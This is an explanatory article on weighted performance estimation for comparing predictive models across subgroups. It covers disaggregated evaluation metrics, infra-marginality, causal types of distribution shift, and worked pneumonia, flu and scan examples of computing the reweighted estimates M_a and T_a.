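# Weighted performance estimation for comparing a model across subgroups

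## Comparing a model's performance across groups of people

Many predictive models produce a number for each person, such as the probability that a patient has a disease. Evaluators score such a model by comparing its predictions with the actual outcomes. In a disaggregated evaluation, they compute the score separately for each subgroup of people, for example by sex, age or ethnicity, without adjusting for other differences between the subgroups. They commonly read a gap between the scores as a sign that the model is unfair to the subgroup with the worse score. Weighted performance estimation adds a second comparison, in which the evaluator reweights the data so that another variable, such as disease severity, has the same distribution in the groups being compared, and then measures how much of the gap remains.

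Evaluators report performance separately for each group because an average over everyone can look good while the model fails one group, especially a small one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made this argument in its January 2025 draft guidance on medical devices that use AI, and added that poor performance in a subgroup could make a device unsafe for the people in it. The agency recommends that manufacturers submit a subgroup analysis plan, which should generally cover sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site and equipment. These recommendations are not binding. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* included a final version among the agency's plans, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that guidance on AI is a priority for fiscal 2027. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy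 studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also encourages researchers to address algorithmic bias and fairness when they report diagnostic studies.

Some competitions now grade models directly on subgroup gaps. In *The MAMA-MIA Challenge* (2026), Garrucho, Joshi and colleagues based half of each team's score on consistency across age, menopausal status and breast density, measured as the difference between the best and worst subgroups. One task was to predict from a breast MRI scan whether chemotherapy would clear the tumour. The only team whose predictions were significantly better than random also had the widest subgroup gap, and it finished thirteenth, below a baseline that guessed at random. Equal scores across subgroups are therefore weak evidence that a model is good, since a useless model can also achieve them. Designing the comparison also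 takes judgement, and *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) examines the choices involved and the tradeoffs between them.

*Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a commercial system in daily use that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, on CT scans. The FDA had cleared the system based on 499 cases, and the public summary of that clearance gave no results by demographic group or type of clot. The evaluation used 30,678 scans from 17 facilities in one health system. The AI flagged 86.8% of the 3,279 scans that showed an embolism. The share was 88.5% for White patients, 85.9% for Black patients and 83.6% for Hispanic patients. The 95% confidence interval for Hispanic patients ran from 76.3% to 89.3%,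 so the data are compatible with no difference between the groups. The share was 87.3% in emergency departments and 83.7% among outpatients.

The type of clot mattered far more. The system flagged 99.3% of saddle emboli, which straddle the point where the main artery divides, and 72.9% of clots in the smallest branches that the authors distinguished. It flagged 89.7% of acute clots and 65.3% of non-acute ones. All of these figures are probably somewhat too high, because the authors took the true diagnosis from reports written by radiologists who had seen the system's flags.

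### A running example and its notation

Suppose a hospital uses a model to estimate the chance that a patient with a cough has pneumonia, and wants to compare the model's performance in two groups of patients. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual notation, which this section follows. X stands for the covariates, which are the facts the hospital records about a patient, such as age, temperature and blood oxygen. Y is the true label, 1 if the patient has pneumonia and 0 otherwise. A is the subgroup, and R is the model's score. A subgroup-agnostic model computes R from X alone, while a subgroup-aware model also uses A.

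The hospital sets a threshold τ to turn a score into a decision. The model flags a patient (Ŷ = 1) when R ≥ τ. Suppose the hospital tests the model on 1,000 patients from each group and gets the following counts.

| Patients | Number | With pneumonia | Flagged, with pneumonia | Flagged, without pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, low oxygen | 500 | 200 | 180 | 60 |
| Group 1, normal oxygen | 500 | 50 | 30 | 45 |
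| Group 2, low oxygen | 200 | 80 | 72 | 24 |
| Group 2, normal oxygen | 800 | 80 | 48 | 72 |

Four common metrics follow from these counts once the hospital has fixed the threshold.

| Metric | Definition | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all patients for whom Ŷ = Y | 85.5% | 86.4% |
| Sensitivity | Share of patients with pneumonia whom the model flags | 84.0% | 75.0% |
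| Specificity | Share of patients without pneumonia whom the model does not flag | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| Precision | Share of flagged patients who have pneumonia | 66.7% | 55.6% |

Group 2 has higher accuracy and specificity but lower sensitivity and precision, so a hospital that reported only accuracy would conclude that the model works slightly better for group 2. Accuracy can be even more misleading in real evaluations. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), the model has an accuracy of 0.89 but a sensitivity of only 0.10 for male patients with a high body mass index. Few of these patients had the condition (about 7%, by calculation), so correct negatives account for most of the accuracy. Precision can also mislead, because it depends heavily on how common the disease is. In *Automatic acromegaly detection using deep learning on hand images*, a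 study of a hormonal disorder that enlarges the hands, the model's sensitivity was 0.89 at one hospital and 0.90 at the other, but its precision was 0.44 at the first and 0.93 at the second. The authors thought that differences in prevalence and case mix were the likely reason.

Three further measures use the score itself and need no threshold:

- Log loss is the average of −log R over patients with the disease and −log(1 − R) over patients without it, taken together, so that confident errors cost the most.
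- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it.
- Calibration means that scores match observed frequencies: P(Y = 1 | R = r) = r for every score r, so that 30% of the patients with a score of 0.3 have the disease.

A model can be well calibrated overall but not in every subgroup. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) checked Google's mammography system on 115,973 British screening examinations. They found that it somewhat overcalled women of Asian ethnicity and women aged 50 to 59 compared with others, though mostly at thresholds outside the range they had selected for use.

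A gap between groups can also appear in the threshold metrics but not in AUC. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models at two US hospitals that record race. No model had a statistically significant race difference in AUC within either hospital, but 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other had a significant difference in false positive rate (1 minus specificity). This pattern arises when a model ranks patients equally well within each group but gives one group higher scores overall, so a shared threshold flags a larger share of both its sick and its healthy patients. Among patients under 40 at one hospital, the models falsely flagged a median of 13% of clear X-rays for Hispanic patients and 28% for White patients. They caught a median of 50% of true findings for Hispanic patients and 70% for White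 patients. It is hard to say which group is disadvantaged without first deciding whether a false alarm or a missed finding is worse.

### Independence, sufficiency and separation

Fairness researchers often state their criteria as claims about independence. Two variables Y and A are independent, written Y ⊥ A, if neither carries information about the other, which means P(Y | A) = P(Y). In the pneumonia example, Y and A are dependent, since 25% of group 1 and 16% of group 2 have the disease.

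Y and A are conditionally independent given a third variable V, written Y ⊥ A | V, if P(Y | V, A) = P(Y | V). Suppose V is blood oxygen, and in both groups 40% of patients with low oxygen and 10% of patients with normal oxygen have pneumonia. Then a doctor who knows a patient's oxygen level learns nothing more about the chance of pneumonia from the patient's group.

Sufficiency (Y ⊥ A | R) means that people with the same score have the same risk in every subgroup, or equivalently, that the subgroups have identical calibration curves. It does not guarantee calibration, because a model could overstate risk equally for everyone. Separation (R ⊥ A | Y) means that among people with the same true label, scores have the same distribution in every subgroup. Sensitivity and specificity are then equal across subgroups at any shared threshold.

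Suppose the hospital uses a deliberately bad model that gives every patient a score of 0.205, the overall rate of pneumonia in the 2,000 patients. The model satisfies separation because the score never varies, but it fails sufficiency because a score of 0.205 corresponds to a risk of 25% in group 1 and 16% in group 2. It is also calibrated over the two groups combined, though it does not distinguish between patients.

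A Bayes-optimal model returns the true probability of the label given its inputs. For a subgroup-agnostic model this is f\*(X) = P(Y = 1 | X), and for a subgroup-aware model it is P(Y = 1 | X, A). The two are equal when Y ⊥ A | X, meaning that group membership adds no information about the label once the covariates are known. A Bayes-optimal model is always calibrated over the population for which it is optimal, but a calibrated model need not be Bayes-optimal, as the constant score of 0.205 shows. Optimality also depends on the inputs, so a model whose only input is a patient's age can be Bayes-optimal and still predict pneumonia poorly. Even a Bayes-optimal model with rich inputs can perform differently across groups, because some groups can contain more hard cases than others.

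### What "confounder" means in a subgroup comparison

In the pneumonia example, blood oxygen is a confounder. Its distribution differs between the groups (half of group 1 has low oxygen, compared with a fifth of group 2), and it is related to how well the model performs.

This use of "confounder" differs from the one in medical trials and economics. When researchers estimate the effect of a treatment, a confounder is something that influences both who receives the treatment and their outcomes, and adjusting for it helps to estimate what would happen to the same person with and without the treatment. Comparing subgroups doesn't require estimating what would happen if a patient's race changed. Pfohl and colleagues assume that unobserved factors that influence X or Y, such as exposure to social conditions that affect health, vary in distribution across subgroups. They explicitly do not treat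 A as a direct cause of X or Y. Adjusting for a confounder in this sense compares performance over the same mix of people, and does not estimate an "effect" of belonging to a group.

In the lung-clot study, Mansuri and colleagues report that 89.3% of the clots found in emergency patients were acute, compared with 82.1% of those found in outpatients. If the system had flagged acute and non-acute clots at its overall rates in both settings, this difference alone would have made its sensitivity roughly 1.8 percentage points lower for outpatients. The observed gap was 3.6 points, so acuity could account for about half of it, though the sensitivity estimate for outpatients is uncertain by about five points in either direction.

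Age plays the same role in comparisons by health insurance. In the data of Lotfinia and colleagues, 81% of the X-rays in the Medicare group came from patients aged 60 or over, compared with 28% in the Medicaid group. Among patients at the same hospital, false positive rates differed significantly between insurance groups for 116 of the 117 models. Among patients at the same hospital and in the same age band, they differed significantly for 18. Smaller samples make significance harder to reach, but they do not seem to fully explain the drop, because the median difference also fell from 0.089 to 0.063, even though the difference expected from chance alone rose from 0.020 to 0.054.

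The comparison by race calls for more caution. In data pooled across hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had a significant difference in AUC by race, but none did within either of the two hospitals that record race. The hospital is a plausible confounder, because all the Hispanic patients came from one hospital. However, the median difference in that hospital was 0.060, about the same as the 0.059 in the pooled data. The difference there was only harder to distinguish from chance, which is weaker evidence of confounding than a smaller difference would be.

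### Two questions that a subgroup score can answer

A hospital may want to know how well the model serves each of its two groups of pneumonia patients as they are. The ordinary subgroup scores measure this. The model misses 25% of pneumonia cases in group 2 and 16% in group 1, and knowing that group 2 has a different mix of oxygen levels does not help a patient in that group whose infection was missed.

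The hospital may also want to know whether the model performs equally well for comparable patients in the two groups. In the counts above it does. In both groups, it flags 90% of pneumonia cases with low oxygen and 60% of those with normal oxygen, and its false positive rates also match. The nine-point sensitivity gap comes entirely from the larger share of normal-oxygen cases in group 2.

Both answers are correct, but they are useful for different decisions. The ordinary scores help determine whether the model is safe to use in group 2, or whether doctors there need a second test. The comparison between similar patients is more useful for deciding how to improve the model's performance. In this example, improving detection in patients with normal oxygen would help both groups, and group 2 the most. Collecting more data specifically from group 2 would be an odd first step. The comparison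 depends heavily on which patients are considered comparable, which the data alone cannot determine.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues introduced the weighted approach to this comparison in *Understanding Subgroup Performance Differences of Fair Predictors Using Causal Models* (2023), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. They described differences in distribution across subgroups as a source of confounding and warned that a badly chosen control variable can produce misleading results. Pfohl and colleagues published the full account at NeurIPS 2025. They built on *Diagnosing model performance under distribution shift* (2023), in which Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky used weighting to study why a model's performance changes between populations.

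## Why the best possible model can perform differently across groups

Suppose a model's risk scores are exactly right for everyone, so that 90% of the people who score 0.9 have the disease in either group. In group a, 80% of people have clear risks (half 0.1, half 0.9) and 20% have unclear risks (half 0.4, half 0.6). In group b, 20% have clear risks and 80% have unclear ones. At a threshold of 0.5, the model correctly classifies 90% of the people with clear risks and 60% of those with unclear risks. Its accuracy is therefore 84% in group a (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60%) and 66% in group b (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60%).

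Half the people in each group have the disease, so a difference in prevalence doesn't explain the gap. The gap also remains with other metrics, since sensitivity and specificity are both 84% in group a and 66% in group b, and the log loss is 0.39 in group a and 0.60 in group b. No model with the same inputs could be more accurate in group b, because the scores already equal the true probabilities and no other threshold gives higher accuracy. The developer could look for more informative inputs, such as a further test for people with unclear risks, or equalise performance by making the model worse for group a.

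An evaluator who sees only the two accuracies can't distinguish this model from one trained badly for group b. The evaluator also can't tell why group b has so many unclear cases. The disease may be harder to recognise in that group, or the hospital may examine those patients with an older scanner. If the scanner is the cause, poor inputs lower the accuracy for group b, even though the model is still the best possible for those inputs.

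### Infra-marginality

Economists and statisticians met the same difficulty when they looked for discrimination in human decisions. The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which compares how often decisions succeed in each group. If police searches of black drivers turn up contraband less often than searches of white drivers, officers may be searching black drivers on weaker grounds. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a simple case in which this inference fails. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. If officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%, their searches succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% for black drivers, even though they hold both groups to the same standard.

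The name refers to the margin, the threshold at which an officer decides to search. Fairness depends on where officers set that threshold for each group, but the success rate is an average over everyone above it, including people far above it. The same success rates can therefore arise from opposite kinds of discrimination. In another hypothetical case from Simoiu and colleagues, officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. These figures can arise when officers search red drivers at a 30% chance of carrying contraband and blue drivers only at 35%, which disadvantages red drivers. If risk is distributed differently among blue drivers, the figures can also arise from thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, which disadvantages blue drivers. Simoiu and colleagues designed a test that estimates the thresholds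 and the distributions of risk together. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that the ordinary outcome test can also mislead in practice.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) extends the argument to algorithms. For a fixed threshold, the distribution of true risk in a group determines an accurate model's error rates for that group. The paper's main example uses records from Broward County, Florida, where courts used a risk score called COMPAS for people awaiting trial. There, 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants were later rearrested for a violent offence. A model fitted to the data ranked defendants about equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.76 for black and 0.75 for white defendants, but its false positive rate was much higher for black defendants. One way to equalise the false positive rates was to discard information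 about black defendants until their AUC fell to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

This is good evidence that a gap in false positive rates need not come from poor predictions, but weaker evidence that the gap in Broward County is harmless, because the argument depends on the estimated risks being roughly true. Rearrest only approximates reoffending, as the paper acknowledges, and if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the records overstate that group's risk.

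### Six ways in which groups can differ

Infra-marginality explains how a difference in risk distributions produces a gap, but not where that difference comes from. Pfohl and colleagues sort the possibilities with causal graphs, diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Prediction runs in the causal direction when the covariates X help to cause the outcome Y, and in the anticausal direction when Y causes X. Forecasts are often causal and diagnoses are often anticausal. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) gives an example of each: predicting a future heart attack from age and cholesterol is causal, and detecting a current one from chest pain and an abnormal heart trace is anticausal.

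In each direction, the groups can differ in one of two simple ways or in both, which gives six graphs. All six describe data that represent the population of interest, so selection bias needs separate treatment.

Suppose first that a model predicts from age and cholesterol whether a person will have a heart attack in the next ten years. Under covariate shift, the distribution of X differs between the groups, but P(Y | X) is the same. For example, one group may be older, but a 60-year-old with a given cholesterol level has the same risk in either group. The case of 84% and 66% is also a covariate shift if people with the same inputs have the same risk in both groups.

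Under outcome shift, the distribution of X is the same in both groups but P(Y | X) differs. Suppose the groups match in age and cholesterol, but people in group 2 smoke more and the data don't include smoking. Among people with a certain age and cholesterol level, 10% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 will have a heart attack. If the groups are equally large, the best subgroup-agnostic model gives all of these people a risk of 15%, which is too high for group 1 and too low for group 2. A subgroup-aware model can give the correct risks of 10% and 20%, but at a threshold of 0.5 it flags none of these people, so its accuracy is still 90% for group 1 and only 80% for group 2.

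COMPAS does not take gender into account, and the same score corresponded to different reoffending rates for women and men. In the Broward County data, according to *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, fewer than 50% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, therefore use separate risk tools for women and men.

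Men and women who come before a court probably also differ in age and criminal history, so COMPAS is likely a case of complex causal shift, in which both P(X) and P(Y | X) differ. In the heart attack example, this would mean group 2 is older and also smokes more.

A model that detects flu from fever predicts in the anticausal direction. Under label shift, the prevalence of Y differs between groups while P(X | Y) stays fixed. For example, 10% of office workers and 30% of teachers might have flu, while in both groups 80% of people with flu and 10% of people without it have a fever. A model that flags everyone with a fever then has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in both groups. Its precision is 47% for office workers and 77% for teachers, because a fever is more likely to mean flu where flu is common. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alzheimer's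 disease, which is more common among older people, and a model that reads brain scans should take this into account.

Under presentation shift, Y is equally prevalent in both groups, but P(X | Y) differs. Suppose that 20% of both younger and older adults have flu, which causes a fever in 80% of the younger patients and only 50% of the older ones. As before, 10% of people without flu have a fever. Flagging fevers is the most accurate rule for both groups, since a younger person with a fever has a 67% chance of flu and an older person has a 56% chance. But the rule's sensitivity is 80% for younger adults and 50% for older ones, and adding age group as an input to the model would not change that.

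Presentation shift is a particular concern in medical imaging. Breast cancer can appear differently in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density. Jones and colleagues conclude that a disease need not be equally predictable in every group, in which case a performance gap alone is unlikely to be a meaningful measure of algorithmic bias. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a group whose members are diagnosed later, so that the disease looks more severe on their chest X-rays. Severe disease is often easier to see, so a model could well score higher for this group even though the health system served it worse.

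In complex anticausal shift, both P(Y) and P(X | Y) differ across groups. For example, younger adults might be more likely to have flu and also more likely to get a fever when they have it.

Label accuracy can also differ between groups. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) describes a dataset in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports more reliably in some languages than in others. The six graphs leave this out because they treat Y as the true label. A model that predicts the recorded labels perfectly would reproduce their errors.

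Jones and colleagues point out that different causal models can fit the same dataset equally well, so choosing among the graphs requires knowing how the data arose. They pair the breast cancer example with one where differing referral policies mean that patients in different places have ultrasound scans at different stages of a disease. Both are presentation shifts, but only one calls for a change in how patients receive care.

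### Which variable explains a gap

The graphs are useful because they determine which variable, if any, an evaluator can hold constant to make a gap disappear. Let V be this control variable, and let m(R, Y) be a person's contribution to a metric, such as 1 for a correct decision and 0 for an error. The average in group a is

E[m(R, Y) | A = a] = Σ E[m(R, Y) | V = v, A = a] × P(V = v | A = a),

where the sum runs over the values v of the control variable. If the pair {R, Y} is independent of A given V, the expected performance at each value of V is the same in every group. A gap can then arise only because the groups have different distributions of V, and it disappears once V has the same distribution in both. Pfohl and colleagues say in this case that V explains the gap.

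They use each graph to work out whether X, Y or R is certain to do this. In the table below, "no" means the graph does not guarantee an explanation.

| Setting | Model | X explains the gap | Y explains the gap | R explains the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Subgroup-agnostic, Bayes-optimal | Yes | No | Yes |
| Covariate shift | Subgroup-agnostic, not optimal | Yes | No | No |
| Covariate shift | Subgroup-aware, Bayes-optimal | Yes | No | Yes |
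| Covariate shift | Subgroup-aware, not optimal | No | No | No |
| Label shift | Subgroup-agnostic, optimal or not | No | Yes | No |
| Label shift | Subgroup-aware, Bayes-optimal | No | No | Yes |
| Label shift | Subgroup-aware, not optimal | No | No | No |
| Outcome, presentation or complex shift | Subgroup-agnostic, optimal or not | No | No | No |
| Outcome, presentation or complex shift | Subgroup-aware, Bayes-optimal | No | No | Yes |
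| Outcome, presentation or complex shift | Subgroup-aware, not optimal | No | No | No |

The entries for X depend on whether Y is independent of A given X, and covariate shift is the only one of the six settings that guarantees this. A subgroup-agnostic model gives people with the same X the same score. Under covariate shift, those people also have the same risk, so X explains the gap even if the model is poor. A subgroup-aware model can give people with the same X different scores, and then holding X constant leaves a gap. The Bayes-optimal subgroup-aware model is an exception because, under covariate shift, it is identical to the Bayes-optimal subgroup-agnostic model.

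In the other five settings, people with the same X can have different risks in different groups. Under label shift, this follows from Bayes' rule. The probability of flu given a fever depends on how common flu is, which is why it was 47% for office workers and 77% for teachers. Knowing a person's group should therefore improve predictions in all five settings, unless the groups barely overlap in X, in which case X already indicates the group.

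Y can explain a gap only if people with the same true label have the same distribution of scores in both groups, a condition called separation. Label shift keeps P(X | Y) fixed, so any score computed from X alone meets this condition. The flu model's accuracy is 89% for office workers and 87% for teachers, and the two differ only because the groups contain different shares of people with flu. Under covariate shift, P(X | Y) changes with the distribution of X. Holding Y constant leaves the gap between 84% and 66% unchanged, since half of each group has the disease.

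The explanation no longer applies if the flu model also uses whether each person is a teacher or an office worker. The Bayes-optimal subgroup-aware model gives office workers with a fever a score of 0.47 and teachers with a fever a score of 0.77. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags no office workers, so its sensitivity is 0% for them and 80% for teachers. Its accuracy for office workers is 90%, up from 89% for the model that doesn't use occupation. The example is extreme because the model has only one input besides occupation, but it shows how a more accurate model can make the groups' sensitivities less equal.

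R can explain a gap only if people with the same score have the same risk in every group, a property called sufficiency. The Bayes-optimal subgroup-aware model always has this property. Its score is r = P(Y = 1 | X, A), so the average true risk among people who score r is r in every group. The best subgroup-agnostic flu model lacks the property. If there are as many office workers as teachers, it gives everyone with a fever a score of 0.67, though their risk is 47% in one group and 77% in the other.

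None of the six settings guarantees equal performance without a control variable, even for a Bayes-optimal model. Some metrics may still be equal by coincidence. Van Amsterdam constructs a case in which two changes in the distribution of risk cancel out and leave the AUC unchanged.

Even where the table has a "no", a variable can explain the performance gap by coincidence. Pneumonia lowers blood oxygen, so the hospital's model in the running example predicts in the anticausal direction. Both the prevalence of pneumonia and the share of pneumonia patients with low oxygen (80% in group 1 and 50% in group 2) differ between the groups, which makes this a complex shift. Oxygen still explains the gap because the two groups happen to have the same risk and the same rate of flagging at each oxygen level.

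Comparisons between clinics, with each clinic treated as a subgroup, provide some evidence for the pattern. If clinics differ only in the distribution of the cause, a well-calibrated forecasting model should keep its calibration while its AUC changes, and a diagnostic model should keep its AUC while its calibration changes. van Amsterdam tested the AUC prediction on 1,170 published validation studies of 342 models for cardiovascular disease. AUC did vary more for forecasting models than for diagnostic ones, but only 16 of the studies concerned diagnostic models, so the support is modest.

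### Good fit brings sufficiency, not separation

Real models are never exactly Bayes-optimal, which raises the question of how far these results apply to them. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, studied models whose developers simply minimise the average prediction error, without any fairness constraint. They measured the sufficiency gap, which is the average difference between the risk at a given score in the whole population and the risk at that score in a person's own group. They proved that it is at most

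4 × √((L(f) − L\*) / κ),

where L(f) is the model's average loss, L\* is the loss of the Bayes-optimal subgroup-aware model, and κ is a constant that depends on the loss function (1 for squared error). As a model approaches the optimum, its sufficiency gap must shrink towards zero. The guarantee is weaker for small groups. Their bound for a single group is three times as large for a group that makes up 5% of the population as for one that makes up 45%.

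More data will not always bring a model close to the optimum. In the outcome shift example, the best subgroup-agnostic model gives a risk of 15% where the true risks are 10% and 20%. Its excess squared error for these people is 0.05², or 0.0025, and more training data cannot reduce it. To remove this error, the developer would have to add group membership, or a variable such as smoking that carries the same information, to the model.

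Separation behaves in the opposite way. Liu and colleagues define the separation gap by comparing each group's average score with the overall average among people with the same true label. For the Bayes-optimal subgroup-aware model, this gap is at least C × Q, where C is the share of the variance in Y that remains once X and A are known, and Q is the average distance between a group's prevalence and the overall prevalence. In the flu example with equally large groups, C is 0.53 and Q is 0.10, so the lower bound is 0.053, which is also the actual gap. Among people with flu, office workers have an average score of 0.38 and teachers 0.64.

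The bound falls to zero when prediction is perfect or when every group has the same prevalence. But equal prevalence doesn't ensure separation. In the 84% and 66% example, the average score among people with the disease is 0.76 in group a and 0.58 in group b, even though half of each group has the disease.

An experiment tested both results on a census dataset of 48,842 people, using logistic regression to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. With more training data, the model's loss and sufficiency gap fell, and the gap for race approached zero. The separation gap did not shrink. Leaving gender and race out of the inputs made calibration only slightly worse, probably because the other inputs carried much of the same information.

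This asymmetry helps explain a public dispute about COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica reported that its false positive rate was higher for black defendants than for white defendants, and the company behind the score replied that its scores were calibrated by race. Both can be true of a model that predicts well, if the rate of rearrest differs between the groups and prediction is imperfect. Sufficiency doesn't establish that a model predicts well, though, because a model that gives every member of a group the group's average risk also satisfies it. Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration within groups is an appropriate standard of fairness only where one would expect unconstrained learning, with enough data, to be fair.

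## Weighting the population to match a subgroup

Suppose a model reads scans from two equally large groups of patients, a and b. In both groups, it is correct on 95% of the easy scans and 70% of the hard ones. But 80% of group a's scans are easy, compared with 40% of group b's. The model's accuracy is therefore 90% in group a (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70%) and 80% in group b (0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70%).

An evaluator who suspects that difficulty explains the gap needs to know how accurate the model would be on the whole population if that population had group b's mix of easy and hard scans. Collecting a new sample with that mix is usually impractical, but the evaluator can estimate this accuracy from the existing data by counting some patients more heavily than others.

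### From one distribution to another

Let P(v) be the share of the population with the value v of the control variable V, and let Q(v) be the share under some other distribution. The average of any quantity g(v) under Q is

Σ g(v) × Q(v) = Σ g(v) × [Q(v) / P(v)] × P(v).

The right-hand side multiplies and divides by P(v), which turns the sum into an average under P, with each g(v) weighted by Q(v) / P(v). Values of v that are more common under Q than under P get a weight above 1, and rarer ones get a weight below 1. For a continuous variable such as age, densities replace the shares and an integral replaces the sum. The identity requires P(v) to be above zero wherever Q(v) is, because weighting can't make up for a kind of patient who never appears in the data.

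*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) connects this identity to importance sampling, a technique from around 1951. Importance sampling estimates an average over a distribution that is hard to sample from by using samples from an easier one. In machine learning, it is best known for its use under covariate shift, where a developer has labelled data from one population and wants to know how a model will perform in another.

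Performance depends on the score R and the label Y, and not only on V. Weighting changes the distribution of V and leaves everything else as it was in the population:

E[w(V) × m(R, Y)] = Σ E[m(R, Y) | V = v] × Q(v), where w(V) = Q(V) / P(V).

The weighted estimate equals the performance in the new population only if people with the same V have the same expected performance in both populations. The developer in the covariate shift case has to assume this, because the new population has no labels yet. When the assumption holds, the correction can be large. In a simulation from *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (2021), a model's mean squared error was 22.5 in the original data and 45.8 in the target population. The weighted estimate, averaged over 10,000 runs, was also 45.8. Weighting can also be accurate for a model with the wrong functional form. For one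 such model, the unweighted estimate was 34.5, while the weighted estimate and the true error were both 66.3.

A subgroup comparison doesn't need this assumption because the evaluator has labels for everyone and can compare the weighted figure with the subgroup's actual performance.

### Why the weight is a membership probability

To give the population subgroup a's distribution of V, the evaluator sets Q(v) to P(V = v | A = a). The weight is then P(V = v | A = a) / P(V = v). By Bayes' rule,

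P(V = v | A = a) = P(A = a | V = v) × P(V = v) / P(A = a),

and dividing both sides by P(V = v) gives

P(V = v | A = a) / P(V = v) = P(A = a | V = v) / P(A = a).

The denominator on the right, P(A = a), is the same for every person, so it cancels when the evaluator divides by the sum of the weights. The evaluator can therefore use the membership probability P(A = a | V) alone as each person's weight.

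In the scan example, 600 of the 1,000 patients have easy scans, and 200 of those belong to group b. The other 400 have hard scans, and 300 of those belong to group b. The membership probability for group b is therefore 1/3 for easy scans and 3/4 for hard ones. Easy scans make up 0.4 of group b and 0.6 of the population, so their ratio of shares is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. For hard scans, the ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 3/2. Each ratio is twice the corresponding membership probability because half the patients belong to group b.

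This form of the weight is convenient when V contains many variables. Estimating the joint distribution of age, blood pressure and twenty laboratory results is hard, but the evaluator only needs one probability per person, which an ordinary classifier can estimate. The weights are also bounded, because a membership probability is at most 1 and so the ratio of shares is at most 1 / P(A = a), or 2 in this example. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out that much of the work on importance weighting has to assume either that such a bound exists or that the ratio is known exactly. Here the bound holds because the subgroup is part of the population. With other reference distributions, the ratio may be unbounded.

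### What M_a and T_a measure

Pfohl and colleagues use these weights to define two quantities. With w_i = P(A = a | V_i) as the weight of person i, the estimate of the first is

M_a = Σ w_i × m(R_i, Y_i) / Σ w_i,

where both sums run over everyone in the evaluation data, including people outside subgroup a. M_a is the whole population's performance after weighting it to subgroup a's distribution of V. The second quantity,

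T_a = E[m(R, Y) | A = a] − M_a,

is the subgroup's ordinary performance minus that weighted figure. If T_a is negative for accuracy, the model does worse on members of the subgroup than on a population with the same mix of V. For log loss, where lower is better, a positive T_a has this meaning.

The calculation of M_b for the 1,000 patients is as follows.

| Scans | Patients in both groups | Correct | Weight for group b | Weighted patients | Weighted correct |
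|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 570 | 1/3 | 200 | 190 |
| Hard | 400 | 280 | 3/4 | 300 | 210 |
| Total | 1,000 | 850 | | 500 | 400 |

M_b is 400/500, or 80%. Group b's ordinary accuracy is also 80%, so T_b is zero. For group a, the weights are 2/3 for easy scans and 1/4 for hard ones. These give weighted counts of 400 and 100 patients, and the model is correct for 380 and 70 of them. M_a is therefore 450/500, or 90%, which equals group a's ordinary accuracy, so T_a is also zero. For both groups, the weighted numbers of patients equal the actual numbers in the group, which is a useful check on the arithmetic.

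A patient's weight depends on the scan, not on the patient's group. A hard scan counts 3/4 towards M_b whether it comes from group a or group b.

Dividing by the sum of the weights is essential here, since dividing 400 by all 1,000 patients would give an accuracy of 40% instead of 80%. Using the full ratios 2/3 and 3/2 and dividing by 1,000 would also give 80%, but in a real sample, estimated ratios rarely average exactly 1. If they averaged 1.03, dividing by 1,000 would give a model that was right about everyone an accuracy of 103%. *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators* (2025), a paper on comparing medical treatments, says that researchers typically expect dividing by the sum of the weights to perform better.

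M_a also splits the difference between a subgroup and the population into two parts:

subgroup's performance − population's performance = T_a + (M_a − population's performance).

The model's accuracy is 85% over all 1,000 patients and five points lower in group b. The second part (80% − 85%) accounts for the whole difference, and T_b accounts for none of it.

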